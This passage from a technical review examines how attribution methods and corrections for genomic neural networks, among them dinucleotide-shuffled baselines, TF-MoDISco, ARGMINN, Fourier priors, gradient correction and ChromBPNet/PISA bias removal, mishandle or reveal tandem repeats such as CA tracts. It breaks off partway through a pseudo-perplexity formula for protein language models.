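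Krismer and colleagues also trained a small network with 11-letter filters and global max pooling to detect binding by the proteins SOX2 and POU5F1 (also known as Oct4). Integrated gradients showed that its predictions relied almost exclusively on the two proteins' motifs. This is a good result for attribution on a small network, but the experiment tested a pair of neighbouring motifs, and a method that produces a clean map in that setting can still fail on a tract of interchangeable copies.

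### When the baseline contains the repeat

A repeat that is also in the baseline gets no credit from DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. This happens easily with dinucleotide shuffling, which rearranges a sequence but keeps the count of every pair of neighbouring letters. SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example*, in the documentation for a popular attribution package, builds its baselines this way. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) averages over ten such shuffles. Dinucleotide shuffling is popular because the pair CG is rare in the genome, and ordinary shuffling would change how often it occurs.

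The tract (CA)₆ contains the pair CA six times and AC five times. Only the original sequence has these counts, because every C must precede an A and every A except the last must precede a C. Every shuffle that preserves the counts therefore returns (CA)₆. The input and baseline are then identical, so every attribution score is zero, even though the sum-pooled network gives an output of 8. A completeness check does not detect the problem, because the scores correctly add up to the output difference of zero.

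The same is true of any tract in which a given letter is always followed by the same letter. This includes runs of a single letter and repeats whose unit has no letter twice, such as CAG. GATA repeats can change because an A may precede a T or a G, so GATAGATA can become GATATAGA. Ordinary shuffling has the same problem only with runs of a single letter.

tangermeme's *Tutorial A1*, part of the documentation for a Python toolkit for manipulating DNA sequences, warns that some regions can't be dinucleotide-shuffled into a new sequence because of their composition or length. This can happen even without a repeat, as in the tutorial's example, CGATG. Requesting 100 shuffles of that region causes an error because all 100 are identical. According to the error message, the program checks for this only when the user requests more than one shuffle. The program always keeps the first and last letters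 of the region in place, so those positions can match the baseline even when the shuffle works.

To make a baseline, analysts usually shuffle the whole input window, which scatters the tract among the other letters. Suppose (CA)₆ sits in 200 letters of otherwise random DNA. If each shuffled letter depends only on the one before it, a rough calculation gives about 0.2 copies of CACACA per shuffle, compared with four in the real tract. The baseline then contains almost none of the repeat, so the tract keeps nearly all of its score.

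When a repeat fills most of the window, the baseline keeps much more of it. A 60-letter CA tract in a 100-letter window has 28 overlapping copies, and the same calculation gives about 13 copies per shuffle, so nearly half of the tract's effect cancels. Some copies in the baseline also fall where the real sequence has flanking DNA, and the flanking letters then get negative scores because they replace a match in the baseline. A tract's score therefore depends on how much of the window the repeat fills, even if the network's response does not.

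A baseline of constant letter frequencies, like the one in the main DeepLIFT simulation of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids this problem but can add a periodic pattern to the scores. With frequencies of 0.2 for C and 0.3 for A, a C differs from the baseline by 0.8 and an A by 0.7. In the sum-pooled example, the scores of the middle letters of the tract then alternate between about 1.07 and 0.93. With an all-zero baseline, they all score 1. The filter gives C and A equal weights, so the alternation comes entirely from the baseline.

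### How TF-MoDISco turns scores into motifs

Distorted scores matter more when a program builds motifs from them. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, by Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), describes the most widely used procedure for this. The program needs an attribution map for each sequence and works better if it also has hypothetical scores, which estimate what each absent letter would score if it replaced the real one. For gradient times input, these are the gradients for all four letters.

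The program sums the scores in a sliding window and compares the totals with a null distribution, usually from shuffled sequences. It takes the window with the largest total, extends it on both sides to make a seqlet, discards all windows that would overlap the seqlet by more than half, and repeats until no windows are left. If fewer than 3% of windows pass the threshold, the program lowers it until 3% do. In a dataset with few real sites, weak windows can therefore pass, including ones that contain only a faint periodic pattern.

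The overlap rule limits how many seqlets one repeat can supply, but a long repeat can still supply several. If the sliding window covers 21 letters and the program adds 10 letters on each side, each seqlet has 41 letters, and seqlets must start at least 21 letters apart. A binding site for a single protein usually gives one seqlet, while a 200-letter CA tract with uniformly high scores can give up to nine, each sharing 20 letters with the next.

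The program then compares the seqlets with each other in two steps. The first is a quick comparison that counts short strings with gaps, weighted by their hypothetical scores. The second is slower, and the program applies it by default only to each seqlet's 500 nearest neighbours from the first step. It slides one seqlet along the other, and at each alignment it computes the continuous Jaccard similarity of their scores $u$ and $v$:

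$$J(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(u_i v_i)\,\min(|u_i|,|v_i|)}{\sum_i \max(|u_i|,|v_i|)} .$$

The best alignment determines the similarity. Alignments must overlap by at least 70%, and zeros fill the gaps at the ends. The program also tries the reverse complement.

Shrikumar and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity over correlation because a few large scores can dominate a correlation. In their example, the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) have a correlation of 0.98 with a track that shares only the 4, and 0.87 with a track that shares everything except the 4. The Jaccard similarities are 4/11 and 7/11, so the order reverses. Jaccard similarity makes sense for noisy motifs, but it also favours repeats, which agree at many positions even if each score is small.

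The alignment step is ambiguous for repeats. Two 41-letter seqlets from the same CA tract whose starts are 21 letters apart don't match at all without a shift, because one begins with C and the other with A. Shifting one seqlet by one letter in either direction matches 40 letters out of a combined 42, for a similarity of 0.95. Shifts of three letters give 0.86 and shifts of five give 0.78. The program accepts twelve alignments in which every overlapping letter matches, and the best two tie. An ordinary motif in the middle of a seqlet has one good alignment, and the similarity drops sharply when the seqlet moves by a letter. For an AT repeat the strand is ambiguous too, because ATATAT is its own reverse complement.

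After the comparison, the program uses the similarities to build a network of neighbours and finds clusters in it. For each cluster, it starts with the seqlet that has the highest total score, adds the others one at a time at their best alignment, and averages the scores at each position. It then trims the ends, clusters the results again, splits clusters that contain two different patterns and merges nearly identical ones. With a repeat, where the pattern begins and ends depends more on the choice of window than on any biological boundary, because the tract usually continues past both ends of the seqlet.

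A few repetitive loci can therefore produce a motif. By default, the trimming step removes the ends of a pattern where fewer than 30 seqlets are centred, or fewer than a fifth of the number at the most common position. In the example above, the centres of the CA seqlets split between two neighbouring positions, so about 60 seqlets would be enough to pass this step, and seven 200-letter tracts could supply them. An ordinary motif that gives one seqlet per site would need at least 30 sites.

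A repeat can also cause a seqlet to join the wrong motif. By default, the program dissolves any cluster with fewer than 30 seqlets and moves each seqlet to the most similar remaining cluster if the similarity is above 0.2. For example, two seqlets might have completely different 8-letter motifs that score 1 per letter, but the same weak repeat, scoring 0.2 per letter, in the other 33 positions. Counting only the actual scores, their similarity is 6.6/22.6, or 0.29, so the shared repeat alone would be enough to move a seqlet.

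Other steps could instead hide repeats. The program discards a seqlet as noise if the rank correlation between its quick and slow similarities to its neighbours is below 0.15. All the seqlets from a clean CA repeat have nearly the same quick similarity to each other, so small differences decide the ranking and the correlation may fall below the limit. The null distribution can have the same effect, because shuffles of repeat-rich sequences still contain copies and raise the threshold for every window. These effects all follow from the published description and its default settings, but how often each occurs in practice is unknown, since neither the technical note nor the comparisons below include a test on planted tandem repeats.

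### What the ARGMINN experiments measured

Tseng and colleagues provide some of the best measurements of how unreliable attribution maps and TF-MoDISco can be on small networks. They designed ARGMINN, a network whose first-layer filters each learn one whole motif, so that a researcher can read the motifs directly from the weights. They compared it with the filters of an ordinary convolutional network, the filters of ExplaiNN (a model that adds up the outputs of many one-filter networks), and TF-MoDISco applied to the ordinary network.

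The ordinary network had three convolutional layers with 8 to 20 filters each, a max pool of width 40 and two small fully connected layers. The simulated inputs were random 500-letter sequences with motifs planted in the central 100 letters. In one dataset, 37.5% of the positive sequences contained only a TAL1 motif, 37.5% only a GATA1 motif, and 25% both, 7 to 9 letters apart. Tseng and colleagues removed chance matches from the random DNA because they estimated that more than 12% of the backgrounds would otherwise contain a perfect six-letter GATA site.

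Tseng and colleagues compared integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and in silico mutagenesis on the same trained network for five sequences from this dataset. The maps were noisy and differed so much that the methods sometimes gave the planted motifs opposite signs. They judged that it was hard even to find the motifs from the maps alone. They describe the network as having near-perfect test accuracy, but their results table lists an accuracy of 0.838 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.910 for the ordinary network on the TAL1 and GATA1 data. Some of the noise may therefore come from the network not having learned the task well.

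The comparison also varies the baseline along with the method. Integrated gradients used an all-zero baseline, DeepLIFT used ten dinucleotide shuffles, and the mutagenesis scores were relative to the average of the four letters at each position. Five examples are not enough to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the baseline. They do show that researchers using different standard settings could reach different conclusions about the same network and sequence.

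The comparison of motif discovery methods is broader, covering six simulated datasets and five experimental datasets on protein binding and DNA accessibility. The simulated datasets contain 11 planted motifs in total, counting a motif again when it appears in another dataset. The totals below are sums of Tseng and colleagues' results for each dataset. An extraneous motif is one that matches none of the motifs relevant to the dataset.

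| Method | Discoveries of the 11 planted motifs | Extraneous motifs, simulated | Extraneous motifs, experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGMINN filters | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Ordinary network's filters | 18 | 22 | 12 |
| ExplaiNN filters | 25 | 13 | 12 |
| TF-MoDISco on the ordinary network | 98 | 43 | 99 |

Every method found every planted motif at least once, but TF-MoDISco returned almost nine versions of each on average, including 17 of the single SPI1 motif in the simplest dataset. Its best match was closer to the planted motif than the ordinary network's best filter in all 11 cases, and closer than ARGMINN's in three. The problem was the number of patterns a researcher would have to sort through. On accessibility data from the HepG2 liver cell line, TF-MoDISco returned 25 versions of the CTCF motif and seven of the FOX motif, but missed four other motifs that ARGMINN found.

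The counts partly reflect the design of the comparison. Each filter gives at most one motif, so a network with eight filters can't have more than eight redundant or extraneous motifs, while TF-MoDISco has no such limit. Tseng and colleagues also cut TF-MoDISco's patterns to the width of the filters, 8 to 15 letters, which could split the credit for longer patterns or remove part of them. But the 43 extraneous patterns in simulated data are still a weakness, because the backgrounds were random and the researchers knew which motifs they had planted.

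The random backgrounds had no planted repeats, so repeats cannot explain the redundancy. Tseng and colleagues attribute it to noisy scores and a fragile clustering step. A redundant or unfamiliar pattern from TF-MoDISco is not good evidence of a repeat, because the program produces many such patterns when there are no repeats.

Another of their experiments is closer to the CACACA example. They trained an ordinary network to 88% accuracy on the SPI1 data and found the short sequence that most strongly activated each filter. They then strung these sequences together in random order to make 500-letter sequences and checked that the SPI1 motif did not appear. The network's accuracy on these sequences fell to 55%. When they kept a real SPI1 motif and surrounded it with sequences that suppressed the filters, accuracy fell to 48%. The network had eight filters of width 10, so a 500-letter sequence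 needs about 50 fragments and each of the eight must occur about six times. The order is irregular, so these are not tandem repeats, but the experiment shows that many copies of a partial match can outweigh the absence of the motif.

ARGMINN resisted this attack, according to Tseng and colleagues, but its design doesn't obviously protect it from a tandem repeat. Its training penalty applies only when different filters respond to the same letters, so a single CACACA filter can respond at every second letter of a CA tract without being penalized.

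ARGMINN's procedure for locating motifs could also miss the tract. It reports a motif where an attention head gives a position a weight of at least 0.9, and the weights over all positions add up to 1. Unless the network also favors one position, four equally good matches would get at most 0.25 each, and the repeat would influence the prediction without producing any reported site, as with global max pooling. Tseng and colleagues didn't test this case.

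### Composition, redundancy and known binding sites

Evidence from larger models suggests that the problem extends beyond exact repeats to DNA whose general composition resembles the motif. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned three DNA models pretrained on genomes to predict binding by five proteins, then measured how well five attribution methods agreed across thousands of sequences. In silico mutagenesis and LIME had the highest average rank correlation, at only 0.37. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed best on the 20 top-scoring positions, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.49 (the number of positions both methods chose, divided by the number that either chose).

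Zhou and colleagues included SP1 and TBP as hard cases because SP1 binds GC-rich DNA and TBP binds AT-rich DNA. For each method, they took the window of the same length as the known binding site that had the highest total attribution, and measured how much of the site it covered. In one of the models, the median overlap for CTCF was above 0.5 with every method, while for SP1 and TBP most sequences had an overlap near zero.

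They also masked letters in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and recorded how quickly the predicted probability fell. For SP1 and TBP it barely fell, and they concluded that none of the methods reliably found the features behind the predictions. Another possible explanation is redundancy. If hundreds of G's and C's are interchangeable evidence for SP1, masking the few with the highest attribution leaves many others, just as breaking one copy of CACACA leaves other copies in the max-pooled tract. The curve would also be flat if the model tended to predict binding for masked sequences, so this experiment can't establish which explanation is right.

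*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), a re-analysis of the audit, objects that the overlap scores have no random baseline, although Zhou and colleagues' own guidelines call for one. A longer site is easier to hit by chance. A method that picked a stretch of $L$ letters at random from a sequence of $N$ letters would cover, on average, a share $L/(N-L+1)$ of a site of the same length. In a 200-letter sequence, this is 0.11 for a 20-letter site and 0.03 for a 6-letter one. Long motifs such as CTCF's therefore have an advantage, and centring the windows on the binding peak increases it. Chance alone doesn't explain a median above 0.5, but it makes the gaps between proteins harder to interpret.

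Another argument in the re-analysis is that if a model can separate bound from unbound DNA by composition alone, an attribution method has no motif to find. A low overlap score is then weak evidence against the method. The same is true if the positive sequences merely contain more CA tracts than the negative ones, because an accurate map would highlight the tracts.

There is also evidence that some diffuse patterns in attribution maps are stable. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues generated 100,000 variants of a DNA sequence, giving each letter a 10% chance of changing. They then computed an attribution map for every variant and grouped similar maps. Scores that appeared or vanished with particular mutations tended to match known motifs, while a diffuse background stayed almost the same across the groups. In fruit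 fly regulatory DNA, this background was often rich in A and T.

The background was nearly identical across attribution methods and very similar in models trained on two different accessibility assays, which Seitz and colleagues interpret as a sign that the background reflects biology. The other studies found disagreement, and the results probably differ in part because Seitz and colleagues averaged maps within groups, which removes much of the noise in individual maps. The agreement between assays makes it less likely that a quirk of one enzyme caused the background. It doesn't show that the A/T-rich DNA is functional, because both models could have learned the same correlation between composition and open DNA.

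A repeat could contribute to such a background because mutations often leave at least one copy of its motif intact. At a mutation rate of 10% per letter, a lone copy of CACACA stays intact in 53% of variants. In (CA)₆, at least one of the four overlapping copies stays intact in 83%. The max-pooled network's output would therefore rarely change, whether or not the repeat does anything in the cell. Seitz and colleagues did not examine tandem repeats separately, so it is unknown how much of the background comes from repeats.

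One could measure the effect of repeats directly by planting the same tandem repeats in the positive and negative sequences of a simulated dataset, and a binding motif only in the positives. The repeats would not help a network predict the label, so any high scores on them would be errors of the network or the attribution method, and any CA pattern from TF-MoDISco would be spurious. A second dataset, in which the number of repeat copies determines the label, would test for the opposite error, where the repeat matters but receives low attribution scores.

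## Whether corrections remove noise or real signal

Methods for cleaning up attribution maps can change how the network trains, adjust the finished scores, or subtract the sequence preferences of the enzyme used in the assay. Periodic patterns make these corrections hard to judge, because the same three-letter periodicity or CA tract can be an artifact in one dataset and real biological signal in another. A correction is safe if it removes only what could never affect the prediction for a real sequence. Any other correction needs a test with a known answer, and few published tests include a periodic signal.

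### A penalty on high frequencies

Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, added a second term to the training loss that discourages scattered scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = 1 - \sum_i w_i\,\hat m_i .$$

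The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. For the second, the program takes the network's input gradients, smooths them slightly and computes their Fourier transform. Here $\hat m_i$ is the share of the total magnitude in frequency bin $i$, and the weights are

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i \le T \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1+(i-T)^s} & i > T. \end{cases}$$

Tseng and colleagues chose the cutoff $T$ assuming that no motif is shorter than six or seven letters, and set $s$ to 0.2. The prior loss is zero when all the magnitude lies below the cutoff. The loss uses shares of the total magnitude and ignores where each wave starts, so it does not depend on the overall size of the scores or the position of the motifs.

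In a 1,000-letter window, a cutoff at bin 150 corresponds to a period of 6.7 letters. Without the smoothing step, the formula then gives these losses:

| Attribution track | Prior loss |
|---|---|
| Smooth wave, period 40 | 0 |
| Smooth wave, period 10 | 0 |
| Random noise | about 0.51 |
| Single-letter spikes every 10 letters | 0.59 |
| Smooth wave, period 3 | 0.74 |
| Smooth wave, period 2 | 0.76 |

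The prior can therefore leave a smooth helical pattern unpenalized. If the network relies on one sharp letter per turn, the harmonics at 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2 letters raise the loss above that of random noise, and training will push the network to spread the importance over neighbouring letters. The three-letter rhythm characteristic of coding DNA raises the loss even further above that of noise. The prior does not remove coarse grids, because a smooth pattern that repeats every 40 letters adds nothing to the loss, even if a max pool created it.

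Smoothing weakens short periods before the penalty applies. A running average over three letters removes a three-letter wave completely. Depending on the width of the smoothing, the prior could penalise a codon rhythm in a mixed track heavily or not at all. Tseng and colleagues recommend moving the cutoff for tasks with different motif lengths, but a cutoff that spares codons leaves only periods below three letters to penalise.

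Tests of the prior covered three sets of protein-binding data and one of DNA accessibility, with one model per set predicting a yes-or-no label and another predicting a whole profile. With the prior, the maps had less high-frequency power, as expected, since training penalised it. Maps from different random starting weights also agreed better in all eight comparisons, by 6% to 63%, though any pressure towards smooth maps would make them more alike.

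The evidence from independent data is better. On simulated sequences with planted SPI1 motifs, the prior raised the share of importance inside the motifs from 22% to 66%. For the profile model of Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2, it raised the share at sites found by a separate ChIP-nexus experiment from 69% to 79%. TF-MoDISco found two known Nanog motifs only when the network was trained with the prior. This is good evidence that the prior removes noise around ordinary motifs, but Tseng and colleagues did not report whether Nanog's helical pattern survived, and did not train on coding sequence.

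In one experiment, the prior suppressed a useful signal. The simulated bound sequences contained up to four percentage points more G and C than the unbound ones. Ordinary networks used this difference more as it became more informative, while networks with the prior did so less. This is an advantage for finding motifs, but composition can also matter biologically, and in that case a network that ignores it loses a real predictor.

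In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of the paper, one reviewer pointed out that an imperfect binding site may have a letter that weakens binding, flanked by letters that strengthen it. An accurate map would then swing from positive to negative and back within a few letters, which the prior would discourage. Another reviewer worried about short motifs, such as those of some RNA-binding proteins, and noted that the Fourier transform treats the two ends of the window as neighbours, so importance at both ends could distort the penalty.

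The reviewers also asked how the prior compares with ordinary regularisation. The paper reports that L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, improved prediction more than the prior did but gave worse maps. The score for overlap between important letters and measured peaks was 0.585 with L2 regularisation, 0.595 with no regularisation and 0.616 with the prior.

The prior changes the network as well as the map, so a rhythm that disappears from the map may have disappeared from the network too. Retraining without the prior is the only way to find out whether the rhythm was there.

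### A direction that no sequence can reveal

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, proposed a correction that leaves the network unchanged. At each position, it subtracts the mean gradient over the four letters:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{b,i} = G_{b,i} - \frac14\sum_{b'} G_{b',i}.$$

Every column of a one-hot encoded sequence sums to 1, so adding 1 to all four weights in one column of a filter and subtracting 1 from its constant $c$ does not change the filter's response to any real sequence. Both versions fit the training and test data equally well, but the change raises the gradient for each letter in that column by 1. The mean gradient over the four letters therefore depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights. Majdandzic and colleagues found that larger starting weights made the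 problem worse.

In ordinary DNA this error looks like random noise, but in a repeat it can look periodic. If we apply the change to the first column of the CACACA filter from the earlier example and scan the tract (CA)₆, matches start at every second letter, so the extra 1 is also added at every second letter. The gradient-times-input scores of the four middle letters change from 3, 3, 3, 3 to 4, 3, 4, 3, although the network's predictions are identical. After the correction, all four letters score 2.25 for either version of the filter. In silico mutagenesis never has this problem, because it compares only real sequences.

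This makes gradient correction the safest of the methods here, since it removes a quantity that doesn't affect predictions for real sequences. But it changes the relative heights of letters. If only A helps at a position, with gradients of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the A's score falls from 2 to 1.5. If T also has a gradient of 2, as it may in the flexible flanks of a motif, the A's score falls from 2 to 1. A periodic A/T pattern can therefore look fainter next to a strict motif after the correction, which is reasonable because replacing A with T at such a position doesn't lower the prediction.

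The correction can't remove a stride artifact. A strided layer multiplies the gradients of all four letters at a position by the same factor, so a 3-to-2 alternation between positions is still 3 to 2 after subtracting the mean. Under integrated gradients, the correction also doesn't change a position's total score if each column of the baseline sums to 1, as with letter frequencies or shuffled DNA. The differences between input and baseline then sum to zero at each position, so a constant added to all four gradients cancels. The correction does change the total score with an all-zero baseline.

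Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on simulated 200-letter sequences with planted motifs, using four small networks and 50 random starts for each. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs for all four gradient-based methods. They also measured the angle between each gradient and the plane of columns that sum to 1. The angle was above 60 degrees at 5% to 15% of positions and above 30 degrees at 20% to 40%. An angle of 30 degrees is not alarming, since the harmless gradient 2, 0, 0, 0 has exactly that angle.

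The real binding data had no ground truth, so the paper used the average attribution map of 50 networks as a stand-in. These networks differed only in their starting weights and number of first-layer filters, so an artifact of their shared pooling layers would remain in the average. The paper states that the correction does not address other sources of noise.

### Sharper filters

An earlier proposal changes the first layer itself. Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, replaced the first layer's ReLU with an exponential, so that a filter's response becomes

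$$h_i = \exp\Big(c + \sum_{j,b} W_{b,j}\,X_{b,i+j}\Big).$$

Each extra point in the sum now multiplies the response by about 2.7, so a good match stands out and the background shrinks towards zero. On synthetic sequences, first-layer filters with this activation learned recognisable motifs more consistently than filters with other common activations.

The pooling determines whether a sharper filter ignores the weak matches in a repeat. If a filter learns the binding energies, an exponential followed by sum pooling computes exactly the sum $\sum_i e^{-E_i/kT}$ that determines a protein's affinity. With the invented numbers from earlier, a strong motif gives 1,050 in ordinary DNA and 2,025 in a CA repeat, so the network weights the repeat correctly. A ReLU filter that added up the logarithms of the same numbers would give 6.9 and 99, which greatly exaggerates the repeat unless a threshold cuts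 off the partial matches. With max pooling, the exponential network gives 1,000 in both cases, so the repeat has no effect on the output.

Koo and Ploenzke also found that networks with better test accuracy did not necessarily give more interpretable maps, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a correction has worked. For example, Majdandzic and colleagues trained ReLU and exponential versions of DeepSTARR, a network that predicts the activity of regulatory DNA for two classes of genes. The correlations with experiment for the two classes were 0.68 and 0.75 with ReLU, and 0.68 and 0.76 with the exponential. The exponential version trained less stably, so they had to lower the learning rate and add dropout, which switches off random units during training. In a separate comparison of models for DNA accessibility, maps from networks with exponential first layers captured known motifs better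 even before gradient correction.

### Enzymes that prefer certain sequences

Networks also learn the sequence preferences of the assay's enzyme, such as Tn5 in ATAC-seq. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, describe and extend a widely used remedy called ChromBPNet. It assumes that the enzyme's preference and the biology multiply:

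$$P_{\text{experiment},i} = P_{\text{bias},i}\times P_{\text{biology},i},$$

up to a constant, so their logarithms add. If the enzyme cuts a site four times as often as average and the biology halves the number of cuts there, the data show twice the average.

ChromBPNet trains two networks in turn. It trains the first, the bias network, only on closed regions, where the enzyme's preference is present but there is little accessibility to learn. It then freezes the bias network, adds its output to that of a residual network, and trains the combined model on the real data. Since the bias network already accounts for the enzyme's preference, the residual network should learn only the remaining signal. Researchers then interpret the residual network alone.

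This approach can fail in two ways. If the bias network learns some biology, the residual network will not need to learn it, and the maps will lose it. Closed DNA is mostly in nucleosomes, so a bias network could in principle learn the ten-letter period in DNase I cuts and remove it. If the bias network instead overestimates the enzyme's preference for some sequence, the residual network has to learn a compensating dip, which would look like biology.

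### One score for every output position

To check what a bias network had removed, McAnany and colleagues used a technique they call PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution). It computes attributions for each output position separately, using DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT averaged over many baselines) with shuffled copies of the input as baselines. In the resulting table, the entry $\mathbb{P}_{i\to j}$ is the effect of input letter $i$ on the prediction at position $j$.

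In an image of this table, an enzyme's cutting preference forms a narrow band along the diagonal, where $i \approx j$, because the enzyme responds only to letters near its cut. A binding motif that opens the surrounding DNA forms a vertical stripe because it affects hundreds of output positions. At a well-studied stretch of fruit fly regulatory DNA, the uncorrected ATAC-seq model showed a strong diagonal band and three faint stripes, one for each motif of the protein Zelda. The bias network showed only the band, and the residual network showed only the stripes.

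The band damages some kinds of map more than others. In their *Supplementary Information for Positional Interpretation of Cis-Regulatory Code and Nucleosome Organization*, McAnany and colleagues compared scores for the shape of the profile with scores for the total number of reads. The correction greatly improved the shape scores. At this location, the scores for total reads already showed the Zelda motifs clearly and did not change.

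PISA also revealed a case in which a CA repeat had both a bias effect and a biological one. In the corrected fruit fly model, a CA repeat lowered the predicted accessibility across about 50 letters and raised it on either side. These effects cancelled in the score for total reads, so an ordinary map showed nothing there. When McAnany and colleagues replaced 712 such repeats with random letters in the model's input, the dip and the raised regions beside it flattened, while the predicted total hardly changed.

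Overcorrecting for the enzyme's sequence preference could create a false dip at CA repeats. Raw reads spike around CA repeats found by sequence alone, and the bias network learned a similar CA motif. But the raw reads dip slightly on average at the repeats the model picked out, and overcorrection cannot change raw data. Because the model chose those repeats, this is moderate rather than strong evidence that the dip is real. McAnany and colleagues cite earlier work in which such repeats increased protein binding and the activity of regulatory DNA. A filter that discarded every CA repeat as enzyme bias would have removed this possible signal.

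### A bias track for MNase

MNase data need a different approach, because no region shows the enzyme's preference by itself. McAnany and colleagues trained a model on yeast data to predict the left and right ends of the DNA fragments separately. A letter that affects where a nucleosome sits should affect both ends equally, while the enzyme's preference at a cut depends only on letters near that cut.

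For a letter $i$ near the left end $j$ of a fragment about 179 letters long, the scores for the two ends are then

$$\mathbb{P}^{\text{left}}_{i\to j} = N_{i\to j} + B_{i\to j}, \qquad \mathbb{P}^{\text{right}}_{i\to j+179} = N_{i\to j},$$

where $N$ is the nucleosome part and $B$ the bias. If the left score is 0.9 and the right score is 0.2, the bias is 0.7. Since attribution scores of this kind add up to the output, summing $B_{i\to j}$ over the letters gives the bias at position $j$. Doing this along the genome produces a synthetic bias track, and a bias network trained on that track can then take its place in the ChromBPNet scheme.

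To measure how much bias remained, they averaged the scores at each distance between input letter and output position and took the height of the spike near the cut:

| Correction | Height of the bias spike |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| Bias network trained on bare DNA cut by MNase | 0.23 |
| seqOutBias, a statistical correction | 0.07 |
| Synthetic bias track from PISA | 0.03 |

The measure somewhat favours the correction method, because the method subtracts the kind of local score that the measure counts. A low spike also cannot show whether the correction removed real local signal along with the bias.

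The motifs are a more informative check. TF-MoDISco returned 40 patterns from the bias network. None resembled a known biological motif, and the most frequent were changes from AT-rich to GC-rich DNA, a known preference of MNase. The patterns from the corrected network were the binding motifs of the proteins Abf1 and Reb1, a CGCG motif associated with the protein Rsc3, GC-rich sequences and runs of A, all of which have known effects on nucleosomes.

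Runs of A are the hardest case because MNase preferentially cuts AT-rich DNA, but stiff runs of A also tend to lie between nucleosomes. They remained after the correction, and the model mapped 12,791 of them. A single Abf1 or Reb1 motif produced a wave of predicted nucleosome positions about 750 letters long, or four to five nucleosomes, so a regular pattern in the output does not require a repeat in the DNA.

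McAnany and colleagues also tested the model's predictions in living yeast. An algorithm searched for three mutations that would move a nucleosome off a binding site in the *PHO5* promoter, and two of the mutations it chose created a new Abf1 motif. When the researchers made the three mutations in yeast, the nucleosome moved as predicted. A second design also worked, but a third did not. These results support the model's account of Abf1, but they do not show that the bias correction was necessary, because the team did not make designs with the uncorrected model.

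### What the subtraction could take with it

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer noted that PISA is DeepSHAP without the usual summing over output positions, and the researchers agreed that the computation is trivial. The more serious objection was to the assumption that a letter affects both ends of a nucleosome equally. Nucleosomes sometimes unwrap partially and fragments vary in length, so the subtraction could be incomplete and real signal could leak into the bias track.

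The researchers conceded this limitation. They retrained the bias network on the 15% of regions with the most uniform fragment lengths, about 1,500 regions, and the result hardly changed. They also varied the assumed distance of 179 letters by up to 10 letters in either direction. When it was off by 5 or more, the bias network began to learn real nucleosome patterns at gene starts, but the corrected model still predicted those patterns well. The reviewer accepted these replies.

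The tests are reassuring about whole nucleosomes but say less about the helical period. Suppose that the real scores near the cut contain a ten-letter wave, and the local fragments are five letters longer than the assumed 179. The subtraction then sets crests against troughs,

$$\cos\theta - \cos(\theta + \pi) = 2\cos\theta,$$

so the wave doubles instead of cancelling, and the bias track absorbs it. A ten-letter wave is the worst case for an error of five letters. The average profile around gene starts would not reveal the leak, because the wave begins at a different place in each gene and the average flattens it.

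Correction may remove some real signal. At one yeast gene, the corrected profile was smoother than the spiky measured one, and McAnany and colleagues attribute much of the difference to noise. But chemical mapping of yeast also shows the ten-letter shifts in nucleosome position, so some of the spikes could be real. Comparing Fourier spectra of the profile before and after correction would help settle this, but McAnany and colleagues do not report them.

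The choice of attribution method also affects whether this signal is detected. McAnany and colleagues also computed PISA tables by in silico mutagenesis, which found the motifs but gave very little importance to the DNA in the body of the nucleosome. They suggest that the signal there is spread over many letters, so changing one letter has little effect, just as changing one copy of a repeat has little effect when other copies remain. Mutagenesis can therefore miss the weak, repeated preferences that make up the helical period.

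### Current practice

In their 2026 review, Nagai and colleagues recommend gradient correction and related methods for the gradient component that one-hot data do not constrain. But they describe a problem that none of these methods solves. Networks are trained for accuracy, not smoothness, so the learned function can be rough between neighbouring sequences. This can make gradients unstable even when accuracy on new data is high.

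They advise using attribution maps to generate hypotheses and testing them with virtual experiments on the network. Removing a pattern from real sequences tests whether the prediction needs it, and inserting it into many random sequences and averaging the results tests whether the pattern alone is enough. For a periodic pattern, one would also vary the spacing, as Avsec and colleagues did with Nanog sites. Running the same experiment on the bias network and the corrected network would show whether a correction had moved the preference for a spacing from one network to the other.

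Nagai and colleagues warn that the test results still depend on how well the network handles unfamiliar input. A CA tract in random DNA, or two binding sites at a spacing that is rare in the genome, may be unlike anything in the training data. A failed test could mean that the pattern is an artifact, or that the network is unreliable on such sequences.

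## Repeated sequences in protein and DNA language models

Language models can also be unreliable on unfamiliar sequences. In a repeat, in-context copying can make a model nearly certain of every letter even if it has learned nothing about the molecule, so treating that certainty as a sign of a good sequence overrates the repeat. Controlled experiments on several protein models provide strong evidence for this effect, but the evidence for DNA models is more limited.

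### Scoring a sequence by its predictability

A masked language model such as ESM2 assigns a probability to each of the 20 amino acids at every hidden position in a protein. After training, a researcher can hide one letter at a time and record the probability that the model gives to the real one. Pseudo-perplexity condenses these probabilities into a single number,

$$\mathrm{PP}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{-i})\Big),$$

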